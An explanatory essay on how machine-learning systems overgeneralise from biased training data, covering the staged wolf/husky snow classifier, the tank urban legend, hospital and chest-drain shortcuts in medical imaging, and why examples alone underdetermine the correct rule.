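# The "any animal in the snow is a wolf" problem: how learned systems overgeneralise from sparse or biased examples

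## What did the wolf classifier do, and what problem does it stand for?

A machine-learning classifier sorts inputs into categories using a rule it finds by training on labelled examples. If the examples are few, or share an accidental pattern, the rule can fit all of them and still be wrong. "Any animal in the snow is a wolf" describes the best-known case, a classifier that learned from photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and then sorted animals by whether there was snow in the picture. The same failure occurs with text, and researchers most often call it "shortcut learning" or "spurious correlation".

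In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, a method that marks the parts of an input that contributed most to a classifier's output. They wanted to test whether such explanations help people notice a bad classifier, so they set out to build one. They hand-picked 20 photographs of wolves and huskies so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They ran the photographs through Inception, an image-recognition network that Google had already trained, and used the values from its first max-pooling layer as features. They then fitted a logistic regression to these features, a simple classifier that multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. Early layers of such networks respond mostly to colours, edges and textures in small patches of the picture, so the classifier had little information about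 the animals' overall shape.

On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" everywhere else, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. Ribeiro and colleagues expected this, since they "trained this *bad* classifier intentionally". They wanted to reproduce under controlled conditions a problem that normally arises by accident, when the way people collect data introduces a pattern that has nothing to do with the task.

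### Who noticed the snow

Ribeiro and colleagues tested 27 graduate students and professors in machine learning and its applications, because the task requires some familiarity with the idea of a spurious correlation. Each subject saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions. Eight predictions were right. In the other two, the classifier labelled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf on bare ground as a husky. The subjects then said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the two animals apart. They answered the same questions again after seeing the same photographs with LIME's explanations. Three independent evaluators read the answers and judged, by majority, whether each subject had named the snow or the background as something the classifier might be using.

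Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned the snow. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the sample is small. The same people also looked at the same pictures twice, and no comparison group took the second look without explanations, so part of the change may come from looking again. But that is unlikely to account for most of the increase from 12 to 25.

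Before seeing the explanations, more than half of the participants did not mention the snow when asked how the classifier worked. They were specialists, and they had only ten pictures to study, including both of the errors that suggested it was relying on snow.

### How the story changed

The experiment has become a cautionary tale, and most people who retell it describe the staged failure as an accident. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, a web essay on an older and probably invented story about a tank detector, reproduces a June 2017 article by Evgeniy Nikolaychuk about a neural network that was supposed to learn the difference between dogs and wolves but learned snow and grass instead. The essay traces the article to its source, which says the classifier was made bad intentionally, and concludes that Nikolaychuk misremembered.

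The researchers' own talks have probably encouraged the belief that the classifier's flaw was an accident. After Singh spoke at a meeting in July 2017, UCI Applied Innovation reported that one of his students had built a wolf and dog classifier in a few hours and that it "seemed to work—at first". *Husky or wolf?* (2017), a notice from his department at UCI that August, repeated the phrase. Singh's slides, *Explaining Black-Box Machine Learning Predictions*, first show a row of predictions with the comment "Only 1 mistake!" and later add the explanations and the line "we've built a great snow detector". This is good teaching, since it puts the audience in the position of the 27 subjects, but a listener could easily conclude that the flaw was an accident. Guestrin (2022), in *AI Ethics*, described the exercise to his Stanford students as training a neural network to tell wolf from husky. Strictly,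 Google had trained the network beforehand, and only the logistic regression on top of it learned from the 20 photographs.

Some versions depart further from the original paper. Aveni's *Chihuahua or Muffin?*, a software company's blog post, dates the paper to 2017 and says the researchers discovered the fault after encouraging early results. It also moves the snow from the wolf photographs to most of the husky photographs, so the model learns that snow means husky.

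The experiment was designed to produce the snow rule, so it shows that this failure is easy to produce on purpose and hard to spot, even for people who know what to look for. If the classifier had learned the rule by accident, as in the other version of the story, the case would show that such failures happen in ordinary practice. Other cases are needed to show how often they happen unintentionally.

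### Four groups of photographs

The failure is easiest to explain by sorting the photographs into four groups, according to the animal and whether there is snow. A group is the set of cases that share both a label and a value of a second property. Ribeiro and colleagues took their training photographs from only two of these groups. The table shows how a rule based only on snow classifies the photographs in each group.

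| Group | Among the 20 training photographs? | Output of the snow rule | Accuracy of the snow rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf, snow | Yes | Wolf | 100% |
| Husky, no snow | Yes | Husky | 100% |
| Husky, snow | No | Wolf | 0% |
| Wolf, no snow | No | Husky | 0% |

The classifier labels an animal a wolf if there is snow and a husky if there isn't, so its accuracy depends only on the mix of photographs in the test set. On new photographs with the same bias as the training set, wolves in snow and huskies without, it scores 100%, the same as a perfect judge of animals. On huskies in snow and wolves on grass it scores 0%, much worse than tossing a coin. On a mixed test set it scores somewhere in between. In the user study, eight of the ten photographs showed either a wolf in snow or a husky without it, so the classifier scored 80%.

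The animal's shape is the *intended feature*, the property the designers want the system to use. Snow is a *shortcut*, a property that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Its association with the label "wolf" is therefore a *spurious correlation*. A husky in snow and a wolf on grass are *counterexamples*, cases in which the shortcut and the intended feature point to different labels.

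Writers use these terms differently. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a "shortcut" as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. "Spurious correlation" is used more loosely. In *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021), a guide for academic researchers, it means the misleading features themselves. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019), it means heuristics that work for most training examples but not all. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) defines it as the association between a class label and an attribute. The survey's definition is the most convenient because it distinguishes the snow from the rule that relies on it. "Clever Hans", after the horse that seemed to do sums but was watching its questioners, is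 another name for the same behaviour, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) adds confounders and biases to the list of overlapping terms.

Actual classifiers are less tidy than the table. In a bachelor's thesis at Utrecht University, *Analysis on Local Model Explanations by LIME*, van Busschbach (2023) rebuilt the experiment with ten training photographs of each animal, again with snow under every wolf and no husky. He used the colour values of the raw pixels in place of Inception's features. On ten test photographs with the same bias, where a rule based only on snow would have been right every time, his classifier scored 70%, mistaking two huskies for wolves and one wolf for a husky. The misjudged wolf had only a small patch of white at the bottom of the picture, and van Busschbach suspects that the two huskies had pale areas in the wrong places. The classifier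 also labelled a separate photograph of a husky in real snow as a wolf, as expected. It was therefore using pale pixels in certain parts of the frame, and "snow" is a human summary of that. "Snow" is also a summary of what the original classifier used, since a light background at the bottom of the picture worked just as well.

### When the cases change

Whether a shortcut does harm depends on where the system's cases come from. The *training distribution* is the range of cases from which the training examples are drawn, together with how often each kind occurs. In the wolf experiment, all the wolves were in snow and none of the huskies were. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a system was trained on and those it is used on. Much of machine-learning theory assumes that training cases and later cases are drawn independently from the same distribution. A lecturer in an MIT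 OpenCourseWare course tells students that this assumption "is never true in the real world".

Many shifts don't affect a given rule. The snow rule would score the same if the wolves in the new photographs were darker or faced the other way. It fails when a shift breaks the correlation it depends on, between snow and wolves, as a winter's worth of pictures from husky owners would.

In the same paper, Ribeiro and colleagues describe a case of this that they did not create deliberately. A classifier was trained on a standard collection of newsgroup posts to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It got 94% right on posts from the same collection that had been kept out of training. LIME showed that its predictions rested on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the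 atheism class. Ribeiro and colleagues then tested the classifier on 819 web pages per class gathered from elsewhere, and its accuracy was 57.3%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

Ribeiro and colleagues also trained a second version after removing many of the features that would not carry over. Its accuracy was lower on the original test posts, at 88.6%, but higher on the new pages, at 69.0%. Anyone who had chosen between the two by held-out accuracy, the usual procedure, would have chosen the wrong one. They remark that many researchers had unwittingly published classifiers for this task that would not generalise. The paper that staged the wolf example therefore also contains an unstaged example of the same problem, involving newsgroup headers.

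Average accuracy can hide this kind of failure when the test set contains only a few counterexamples. Researchers therefore also report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the system does worst. For the snow rule it is 0%, however many easy photographs one adds to the test. Sagawa and colleagues measured it on Waterbirds, a dataset they made by combining photographs of birds with photographs of backgrounds, so that waterbirds mostly appeared over water and landbirds mostly over land. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 showed a waterbird on land. They trained a network in the ordinary way, by minimising average error on the training examples. On test images it reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% in its worst group. Because 60.0% is well above zero, the network must have been using the bird to some extent as well as the background, which shows that a real system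 can rely on a shortcut in part.

### Why this is not memorisation

The wolf classifier learned a shortcut, though it is commonly said to have memorised its training photographs. These are different faults, and the usual test catches only memorisation. Owkin's *Overfitting*, an entry in a biotechnology company's glossary, uses the wolf story (again told as an accident that researchers found later) as its example of an algorithm that memorises everything about its training data, including irrelevant details. Some people do use "overfitting" more broadly, for any rule that fits the training data too closely.

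A system that has only memorised its examples does well in training but badly on new photographs, even ones from the same source. The snow classifier applied one consistent rule to 60 photographs that were not in its training set. Testing on held-back examples can therefore detect memorising but not the snow shortcut, because the held-back wolves stand in snow too. Eliezer Yudkowsky drew this distinction in 2008 in his telling of the tank story, which the web essay on the legend reproduces. His imagined researchers use their held-back photographs to rule out a hundred memorised special cases, but miss the weather that all their photographs have in common. Adding photographs from the same source makes memorising harder, but the snow rule would work just as well on a thousand more photographs of wolves in snow.

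The two faults can occur together, and the Waterbirds figures suggest that they did. The network classified every training image correctly. It also classified 97.3% of new images correctly overall, so it had learned something general, but its accuracy on new images in its worst group was only 60.0%. A plausible reading is that the network learned a rule that relied on the background and memorised many of the counterexamples as exceptions, although accuracy figures alone cannot establish what happens inside a network.

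### Wolves on grass and cows in snow

The snow rule causes two kinds of error. It labels huskies in snow as wolves and wolves on grass as huskies. People tend to remember only one of these. The Owkin entry mentions only the missed wolves, and the phrase "any animal in the snow is a wolf" covers only the false ones. Which error matters more depends on the use. Singh asked his audience to imagine choosing a dog for adoption from a photograph. The more worrying error there is labelling a wolf as a husky, because someone could adopt the wolf. Labelling a husky as a wolf only means that they pass over a suitable dog.

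The words "any animal" also go beyond what the experiment showed, since Ribeiro and colleagues tested only wolves and huskies. The step to other animals is an inference from the form of the classifier. Logistic regression computes a score *s* = *w*·*x* + *b*, where *x* is the list of features, *w* the list of learned weights and *b* a constant, and then sets

P(wolf) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)), P(husky) = 1 − P(wolf).

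The probabilities for "wolf" and "husky" always add up to 1, so the classifier gives every photograph one of those labels, even if it shows neither animal. If the score depends mainly on pale pixels low in the frame, the classifier should label a cow in snow as a wolf and the same cow in a summer meadow as a husky. It should also label an empty snowfield as a wolf and an empty meadow as a husky. Wolfram's *Neural Network Sensitivity Map*, a software example, similarly supposes that a deer in snow would be labelled a wolf.

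The closest measurement comes from *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark of dog breeds against varied backgrounds. In one of its hardest settings, the test images showed dachshunds in snow, while the breed that most often appeared in snow during training was the labrador. An ordinarily trained model's most frequent confusion was to label dachshunds as labradors. Every breed had the same number of images, so a surplus of labradors cannot explain the error, and *Spawrious* conjectures that the model relied on the background. This extends the snow rule from a choice between two animals to a choice among several. However, the model had trained on dachshunds and had a label for them, whereas the wolf classifier had neither trained on cows nor had a label for them. A cow's texture could change the classifier's score in ways that no one has measured, and a large dark cow might hide enough of the pale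 ground to be labelled a husky.

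## Where else has the same failure been found, and which stories are legend?

Long before the wolf example, teachers of machine learning warned their students with a story about tanks. In Neil Fraser's 1998 version, which is typical, the Pentagon wants a neural network that can spot tanks hiding among trees. Researchers take 100 photographs with a tank and 100 without, train the network on half of each and lock the rest in a vault. The network classifies every photograph from the vault correctly. The Pentagon is still a little suspicious and commissions a new set, on which the network does no better than guessing. Eventually someone notices that the researchers photographed all the tanks on cloudy days and all the empty woods on sunny ones, so the network has learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks.

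Nobody has found an original record of the tank story. Gwern Branwen, who publishes long research essays on his website, looked for one for more than five years, and several others have also looked. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects more than twenty versions, none of which leads to a primary source. Writers who cite anything usually cite something recent, such as a 1992 article by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, and the story can't be traced further back from there. That article calls the story a "legend", but Hubert Dreyfus's book of the same year tells it as fact in nearly the same words.

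The versions contradict one another on almost every point. The Dreyfuses put the tanks in sunshine and the empty woods under cloud, the reverse of Fraser's version. In other versions, the network separates American tanks from Russian ones, or real tanks from plywood cutouts. It turns out to have learned the weather, the time of day or, as the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky told it in 2011, a difference in how two rolls of film were developed. The researchers discover the mistake within hours, in front of an audience of officers or, according to a 2002 lecture at Rice University, in a field test where unmanned tanks fire on everything as soon as the sky turns hazy.

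The tank story probably began as a question. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote to Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2013 that about fifty years earlier he had heard a talk in Los Angeles about a network that detected tanks in photographs. At the end he said that the picture with the tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day, so the network might only have learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. He did not claim that anyone ever confirmed this.

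Branwen connects this talk with work that Laveen Kanal and a colleague did at Philco-Ford in 1962 and 1963 on tanks in aerial photographs. Their 1964 paper reports no failure. An earlier study from the same project describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness from the pictures, which would make Fredkin's explanation unlikely. The Army then classified the final reports, so the researchers could not publish a reply, and Branwen conjectures that people came to repeat the question as fact. The link between Fredkin's talk and Kanal's project is also conjecture.

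No one has found a source for the tank story, but the Army classified the reports, so some tank detector may still have learned to recognise the weather. Because every detail of the story varies between tellings, it isn't evidence of how often the failure happens. Estimating that requires cases described by someone involved, preferably with measurements.

### Bubbles, boats and a copyright tag

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, has described a case from his own work, which Branwen quotes. His project needed photographs of 54 classes of insects. The specimens were in vials, boxed by class, and the students he hired photographed one box at a time, and so one class at a time. The vials contained alcohol, in which bubbles formed that differed from day to day. The resulting classifier was "surprisingly good". Then an attribution map, which shows which parts of an input contributed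 most to a model's output, revealed that the classifier was using the bubbles and not the insects. Dietterich advises randomising the order of the work even if you don't know what you are guarding against.

Other first-hand accounts follow the same pattern. Gidi Shperber entered a competition to identify fish in photographs from fishing boats and had a nearly perfect classifier almost at once. It failed on the organisers' validation set because it was using the boat to identify the kind of fish. In the interview where he told the tank story, Minsky also described a friend in Italy who had trained a perceptron (an early kind of neural network) to distinguish the sheet music of Bach chorales from that of chorales by conservatory students. Minsky noticed that in one corner of the page, one set had single whole notes and the other usually had four quarter notes. His friend checked and agreed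 that this was how the machine told them apart.

An example almost as famous as the wolf comes from Lapuschkin and colleagues, who reported in 2019 that a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of labelled photographs, recognised horses by a copyright tag. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, list it next to the wolf among popular examples, but don't mention that the classifier was an older design, which fits a simple classifier to hand-made descriptions of small image patches. According to Branwen, a neural network trained on the same photographs relied on the right parts of the horse, although it may have recognised aeroplanes by the sky behind them.

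Microsoft Azure's commercial image-recognition service made the same kind of mistake. In *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep*, Shane (2018) gave it pictures of green, treeless hillsides, and it tagged sheep that weren't there. She and her readers then tried pictures of sheep in odd places, mostly with a different captioning program. The programs labelled sheep indoors as cats, sheep on leashes as dogs, and goats in trees as birds. Like the snow rule, they reported an animal where there was only its usual background and missed one where the background was unusual. The tests were informal, and Shane gives no count of the pictures the programs got right.

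### Pneumonia at three hospitals

Medical imaging provides better measurements, because researchers can train a model on one hospital's patients and test it on another's. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues did this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York, and a network in Indiana. The label "pneumonia" applied to 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images, but only 1.2% of the NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's. Mount Sinai's patients were sicker, as most of its images came from portable machines used for people too unstable to move. Its definition of a positive case was also broader, and included images where the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

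The next table shows AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen image with the disease higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, mixed | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
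| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on data from both Mount Sinai and the NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from the two hospitals combined, but within either hospital it performed about the same as the model trained there alone. Its advantage appears only when the test mixes the hospitals, so it must come from pairs in which one patient was at Mount Sinai and the other at the NIH.

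Given one image with pneumonia and one without, a model can usually rank the two correctly without looking at the lungs. Across the two hospitals, 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the images without it came from the NIH. A rule that rates every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient therefore ranks about 73% of such pairs correctly, gets about 2% wrong and ties on the rest. Counting each tie as half correct gives an AUC of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on their test images.

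A second network, trained to identify which hospital an image came from, was right on more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

To test whether the difference in disease rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and changed only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. With 5% at each, the model scored 0.739 on its own hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on its own hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. One of the other three sets had a milder imbalance towards Mount Sinai, and two had most of their cases at the NIH. Whichever hospital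 had more cases, a steeper imbalance raised the model's score on its own hospitals and lowered it in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are imprecise, but because only the division of cases varied, the experiment is the best evidence in this literature that a hospital shortcut can cause the loss in performance.

Despite the fall from 0.931 to 0.815, the model was no worse in Indiana than it had been inside either of its own hospitals. When the researchers set it to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, it correctly cleared 71% of the other patients in the mixed test, but only 23% in Indiana and 23% at the NIH. A hospital in Indiana that bought the model based on the mixed figures would have been badly misled, because the model had never performed that well within either of its own hospitals.

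Staying inside one hospital would not have removed the problem either. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell inpatients from emergency patients in every test image, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the colours inverted. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they went through the images by hand. The study was retrospective and used a simulated screening task, and no patient's care depended on the model.

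### Collapsed lungs that doctors had already treated

A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, can be fatal if untreated. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on the NIH's 112,120 images to reproduce a published model said to rival radiologists. A radiologist reviewed the network's errors and found that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. Oakden-Rayner, who is a radiologist, then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set as drained or undrained.

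Four in five of the pneumothorax cases had a chest drain. The network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Patients without a drain usually haven't been treated yet, so the network did worst on those who needed it most. The counterexamples were already in the original test set, so finding the failure didn't require data from a new hospital. The overall AUC hid it, much as the average score on the Waterbirds dataset hides errors on the few waterbirds pictured on land.

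These figures alone don't prove that the network was looking for tubes. Undrained collapses might also be smaller and harder to see, and the same paper reports that a hip-fracture model missed more of the subtle fractures with no shortcut involved. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) adds some of the missing evidence. Earlier work had found that pneumothorax models perform differently on men and women, who also differ in how often they have drains. The researchers found a clear gap between the sexes in the natural mix of patients (p < 0.001), but no significant gap after balancing the data by drain (p > 0.1). They conclude that the drain shortcut accounts for a large part of the gap. A non-significant result can hide a small remaining difference, but the change is hard to explain if the models ignored the drains.

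Other hospitals use the same tubes, so this shortcut may pass a test at a new hospital. Zech and colleagues had already warned about it. A model that relies on the tube might do well at every hospital that tests it on old images, then miss a collapsed lung in an emergency department patient who has no tube yet.

### COVID-19 and the origin of the picture

In 2020 several research groups announced networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, assembled a dataset like the ones these groups had used. The positive examples were 408 images from an online collection drawn from figures in scientific papers and from websites. The negative examples were the NIH's 112,120 images, taken at a single hospital years before the pandemic. Every difference between the two sources,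 medical or not, therefore matched the label perfectly, as in the wolf experiment, though here nobody intended it.

Their own networks, trained on these data, did very well on held-back images from the same two sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia. The team then tested other explanations for the loss. Simpler models lost as much, as did models tested only on COVID-19 cases in which a radiologist had seen signs of the disease. This second result rules out the explanation that the Spanish patients' lungs looked too healthy.

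Attribution maps highlighted the letters in the corner that mark left or right, arrows drawn on the published figures, the image edges and the position of the shoulders. DeGrave and colleagues tested the left-or-right markers by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. The log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. These results come from only one pair of images.

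Better data did not solve this, though DeGrave and colleagues had expected it to. They trained a second set of networks only on Valencian images, with positive and negative cases from the same region. These networks again performed well on images from the same source and poorly on images from elsewhere. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports more encouraging results for professional curation. Its networks, which test a dataset for particular shortcuts, found telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a collection assembled by computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of those three came from the same Valencian project. The two results are compatible because a detector for sharpness and contrast would not pick up shortcuts based on markers or shoulders.

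DeGrave and colleagues also warn that the measured drop in performance understates the problem. A network can recognise a patient's sex, or whether the X-rays passed from front to back, about as well at a new hospital as at the old one. If these features correlate with COVID-19 at both hospitals, some of the performance that remains at the new one also comes from shortcuts. They estimate that only a minority of the original performance came from signs of the disease. These were research models, and the team's own department describes errors that could follow if such models were used in clinics (Allen School, 2021).

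### Pen marks on skin

In the skin-cancer case, Winkler and colleagues in 2019 tested Moleanalyzer-Pro, a commercial network that rates photographs of skin lesions. Doctors sometimes mark suspicious lesions with a purple surgical pen, so the researchers compared photographs of lesions before and after marking. The ink raised the network's estimate that a lesion was malignant. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*, summarising this kind of result, reports that several benign moles were reclassified as malignant and that specificity, the share of harmless lesions a system correctly clears, fell significantly.

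Journalists reported a similar effect in another skin-cancer classifier, by Esteva and colleagues. Dermatologists tend to lay a ruler beside a lesion only when it worries them, and the classifier was more likely to call a lesion malignant when the picture included a ruler. Neither finding shows how often the systems would be wrong in a clinic, where doctors have a reason for using the ink and rulers.

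### Are medical systems better now?

Many of these results are several years old and come from models that are small by present standards. Newer work shows that researchers are still studying the same problems, but it provides less evidence about patients. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) still uses chest drains as its test case. Years after Oakden-Rayner's audit, the labels supplied with CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays, still don't show which of the collapsed lungs had a drain. Other researchers had since labelled a subset, and the study used those labels to train a separate network to detect drains in the rest. That network was imperfect (an AUC of 0.84 on 60 images).

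*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines newer models that take both images and text, some general-purpose and some adapted to medicine. It reports that a model can have respectable average accuracy yet fail badly on a particular diagnosis, and presents this as related to the drain problem. In both cases an average score hides the failure, but a model can fail on a diagnosis for many reasons other than a shortcut. The result supports checking each diagnosis separately, but it doesn't establish whether newer models rely on tubes and tokens as the older ones did.

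### Systems that decide or act

A classifier that mislabels a picture does no harm until someone acts on the label. The following systems were closer to action.

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described an earlier project to predict which pneumonia patients were at high risk of dying, so that hospitals could admit those and treat the others at home. One of the models learned that asthma lowers the risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment reduced deaths. A hospital that followed the model would have sent these patients home. The team caught the mistake because this model produced rules that a person could read. They decided against using a more accurate neural network because it might have learned the same thing, or something worse, and no one could have read its rules to check.

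A classifier that relies on snow fails when the photographs change for some outside reason. The asthma rule, by contrast, would have kept predicting correctly at any hospital with the same practices until someone used it to decide who got intensive care, because that use would itself have caused the distribution shift.

The well-known US Air Force case shows a system failing when conditions change, but it may or may not involve a shortcut. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson about an experimental program for recognising targets. The program had worked well on data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at a slant. On data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time". The 90% was the program's own confidence in its answers,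 not an accuracy that anyone had measured or promised. Simpson found this more worrying than the low accuracy, with good reason, because a confident wrong answer gives an operator no warning. The angle, the sensor and the number of missiles all changed together, and Simpson named no feature that the program had wrongly relied on.

There is no such doubt about the game agent. CoinRun is a simple platform game in which a player earns a reward for reaching a coin. In the standard version, the coin is always at the far end of the level, so "get the coin" and "get to the end" earn the same reward in training. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to test what an agent had learned. The agent often ran past it to the end of the level, jumping over the obstacles as skilfully as before. A classifier that relies on a shortcut usually just gives wrong answers on counterexamples, whereas this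 agent still played competently but headed for the wrong place. No one was at risk, and the researchers moved the coin on purpose, but the correlation was an ordinary feature of a widely used game.

### Is the problem real but exaggerated?

Branwen thinks the tank story has led people to overestimate the danger. If biased data often ruined systems in use, he argues, critics would have plenty of real examples and would not need to repeat a fifty-year-old fiction. By his account, standard tests on held-back data caught most of the real cases he lists. He also cites a 2011 comparison of image collections by Torralba and Efros, in which a car detector trained on one collection fell from 57% to 36% when tested on another. That is a large drop, but none of the detectors fell to nearly zero, so all had learned something that carried over.

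Some of the evidence supports him. None of the hospital models above fell to chance level at a new site, not even those that Zech and colleagues deliberately trained on lopsided data. Two of their five comparisons between home and outside hospitals showed no significant loss. Only the sheep and pen-mark cases in this section come from products that people were using.

The claim about routine checks is weaker. It fits the fish case, where the organisers' validation set exposed the model's reliance on boats. But Dietterich credits an attribution map with revealing the bubbles, and his classifier's accuracy had reassured him. A radiologist noticed the drains by reading through errors, and the hospital effect was found because somebody obtained images from other hospitals. The pneumonia and COVID-19 models had scored well in standard tests on held-back data from the same source, and other groups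 had already published similar models. Branwen also expects crude tricks such as measuring brightness to be unlikely, because developers usually start from a network trained on millions of varied photographs and then fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller, more specific set). He may be right about brightness, but Zech and colleagues and DeGrave and colleagues both started from such networks, and theirs still learned to use hospital markers.

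Branwen's argument about the pen marks is harder to dismiss. A purple line means that a doctor was worried, and doctors are often right to worry, so a system that takes the line into account may be more accurate in real clinics. But an accurate system may still add little to the doctor's judgement. A chest drain is even better evidence of a collapsed lung than ink is of cancer, and this is true at every hospital, but detecting the drain is no use to the doctor who put it there. In the same way, a skin-cancer system that responds to the pen may partly be repeating the doctor's own suspicion. Branwen proposes a field trial that would follow patients until their diagnoses were certain. That would measure the system's accuracy with the marks present, but finding out what it adds to the doctor's judgement would also require testing it on unmarked lesions.

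He also argues that the fault tends to correct itself, because each error a system makes in use supplies a new counterexample for the next round of training. This only works if someone notices the error. A shop that sorts fish by species may notice the same day, but in the asthma case the counterexamples would have been patients who died at home.

Nobody knows how common the failure is, and confident claims either way rest on few cases. Delzer and Bender write that such shortcuts "commonly occur" in safety-critical medical tasks, citing five publications, including Zech's pneumonia study and Oakden-Rayner's work on drains. Estimating a rate would also require knowing how many systems were checked and found sound. Zech and colleagues come closest to providing a rate. They found a significant loss in performance in three of five comparisons, but their study covered one disease, one type of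 network and three hospital systems.

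## Why can the examples alone not say which rule is right?

A rule based on the animal's shape and a rule based on snow give the same answers on the 20 training photographs in the wolf experiment. Suppose, for simplicity, that a classifier's only information about each photograph is whether the animal is shaped like a wolf and whether there is snow. The training examples include only two of the four possible combinations, wolves in snow and huskies without snow. A rule can give either label to each of the other two combinations, so four rules fit every example.

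| When the rule answers "wolf" | Wolf, snow (in training) | Husky, no snow (in training) | Husky, snow | Wolf, no snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf's shape | Wolf | Husky | Husky | Wolf |
| Snow | Wolf | Husky | Wolf | Husky |
| Wolf's shape or snow | Wolf | Husky | Wolf | Wolf |
| Wolf's shape and snow | Wolf | Husky | Husky | Husky |

Anyone who knows what "wolf" means will pick the first rule, but that knowledge isn't in the photographs. Someone sorting the same pictures into winter and summer would make the same two piles, and for that task the second rule would be right. Philosophers call this underdetermination, which means that the evidence fits several hypotheses and doesn't determine which is true.

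Real photographs have far more than two properties, and the number of possible rules grows very quickly as properties are added. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, give an example in which someone tries to predict whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from three yes-or-no properties (temperature, colour and smell). There are eight kinds of bowl and 256 ways to label them as tasty or not. Once the person has tasted six kinds, four labellings of the other two remain. Whatever a learner predicts for those two, it gets both right under one labelling, one right under two, and neither right under the last. With ten properties there are 1,024 kinds of case, and 20 examples of different kinds leave 2^1004 rules that fit perfectly.

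### Why every learner needs an assumption

To classify a new photograph, a learner has to prefer some of the rules that fit the examples to others. Whatever produces this preference is its *inductive bias*. "Bias" doesn't imply a fault here. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner without one could not generalise at all, and the table shows why. Two of the four rules label a husky in snow "wolf" and two label it "husky", so a vote among them is tied. If every labelling is allowed, the same tie occurs for every kind of case the learner hasn't seen, however many properties there are. *No Free Lunch Theorems*, a reference site on the subject, traces the idea back to the philosopher David Hume, who argued in 1739–40 that past experience gives us no reason to infer anything about objects beyond it.

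The best-known mathematical version is in Wolpert's *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), which compares learning methods by their error on cases outside the training set. Wolpert showed that, loosely speaking, for any two methods, each beats the other under equally many possible true rules. This holds even if one is cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing whichever method does best on held-back examples, and the other is "anti-cross-validation", which chooses whichever does worst.

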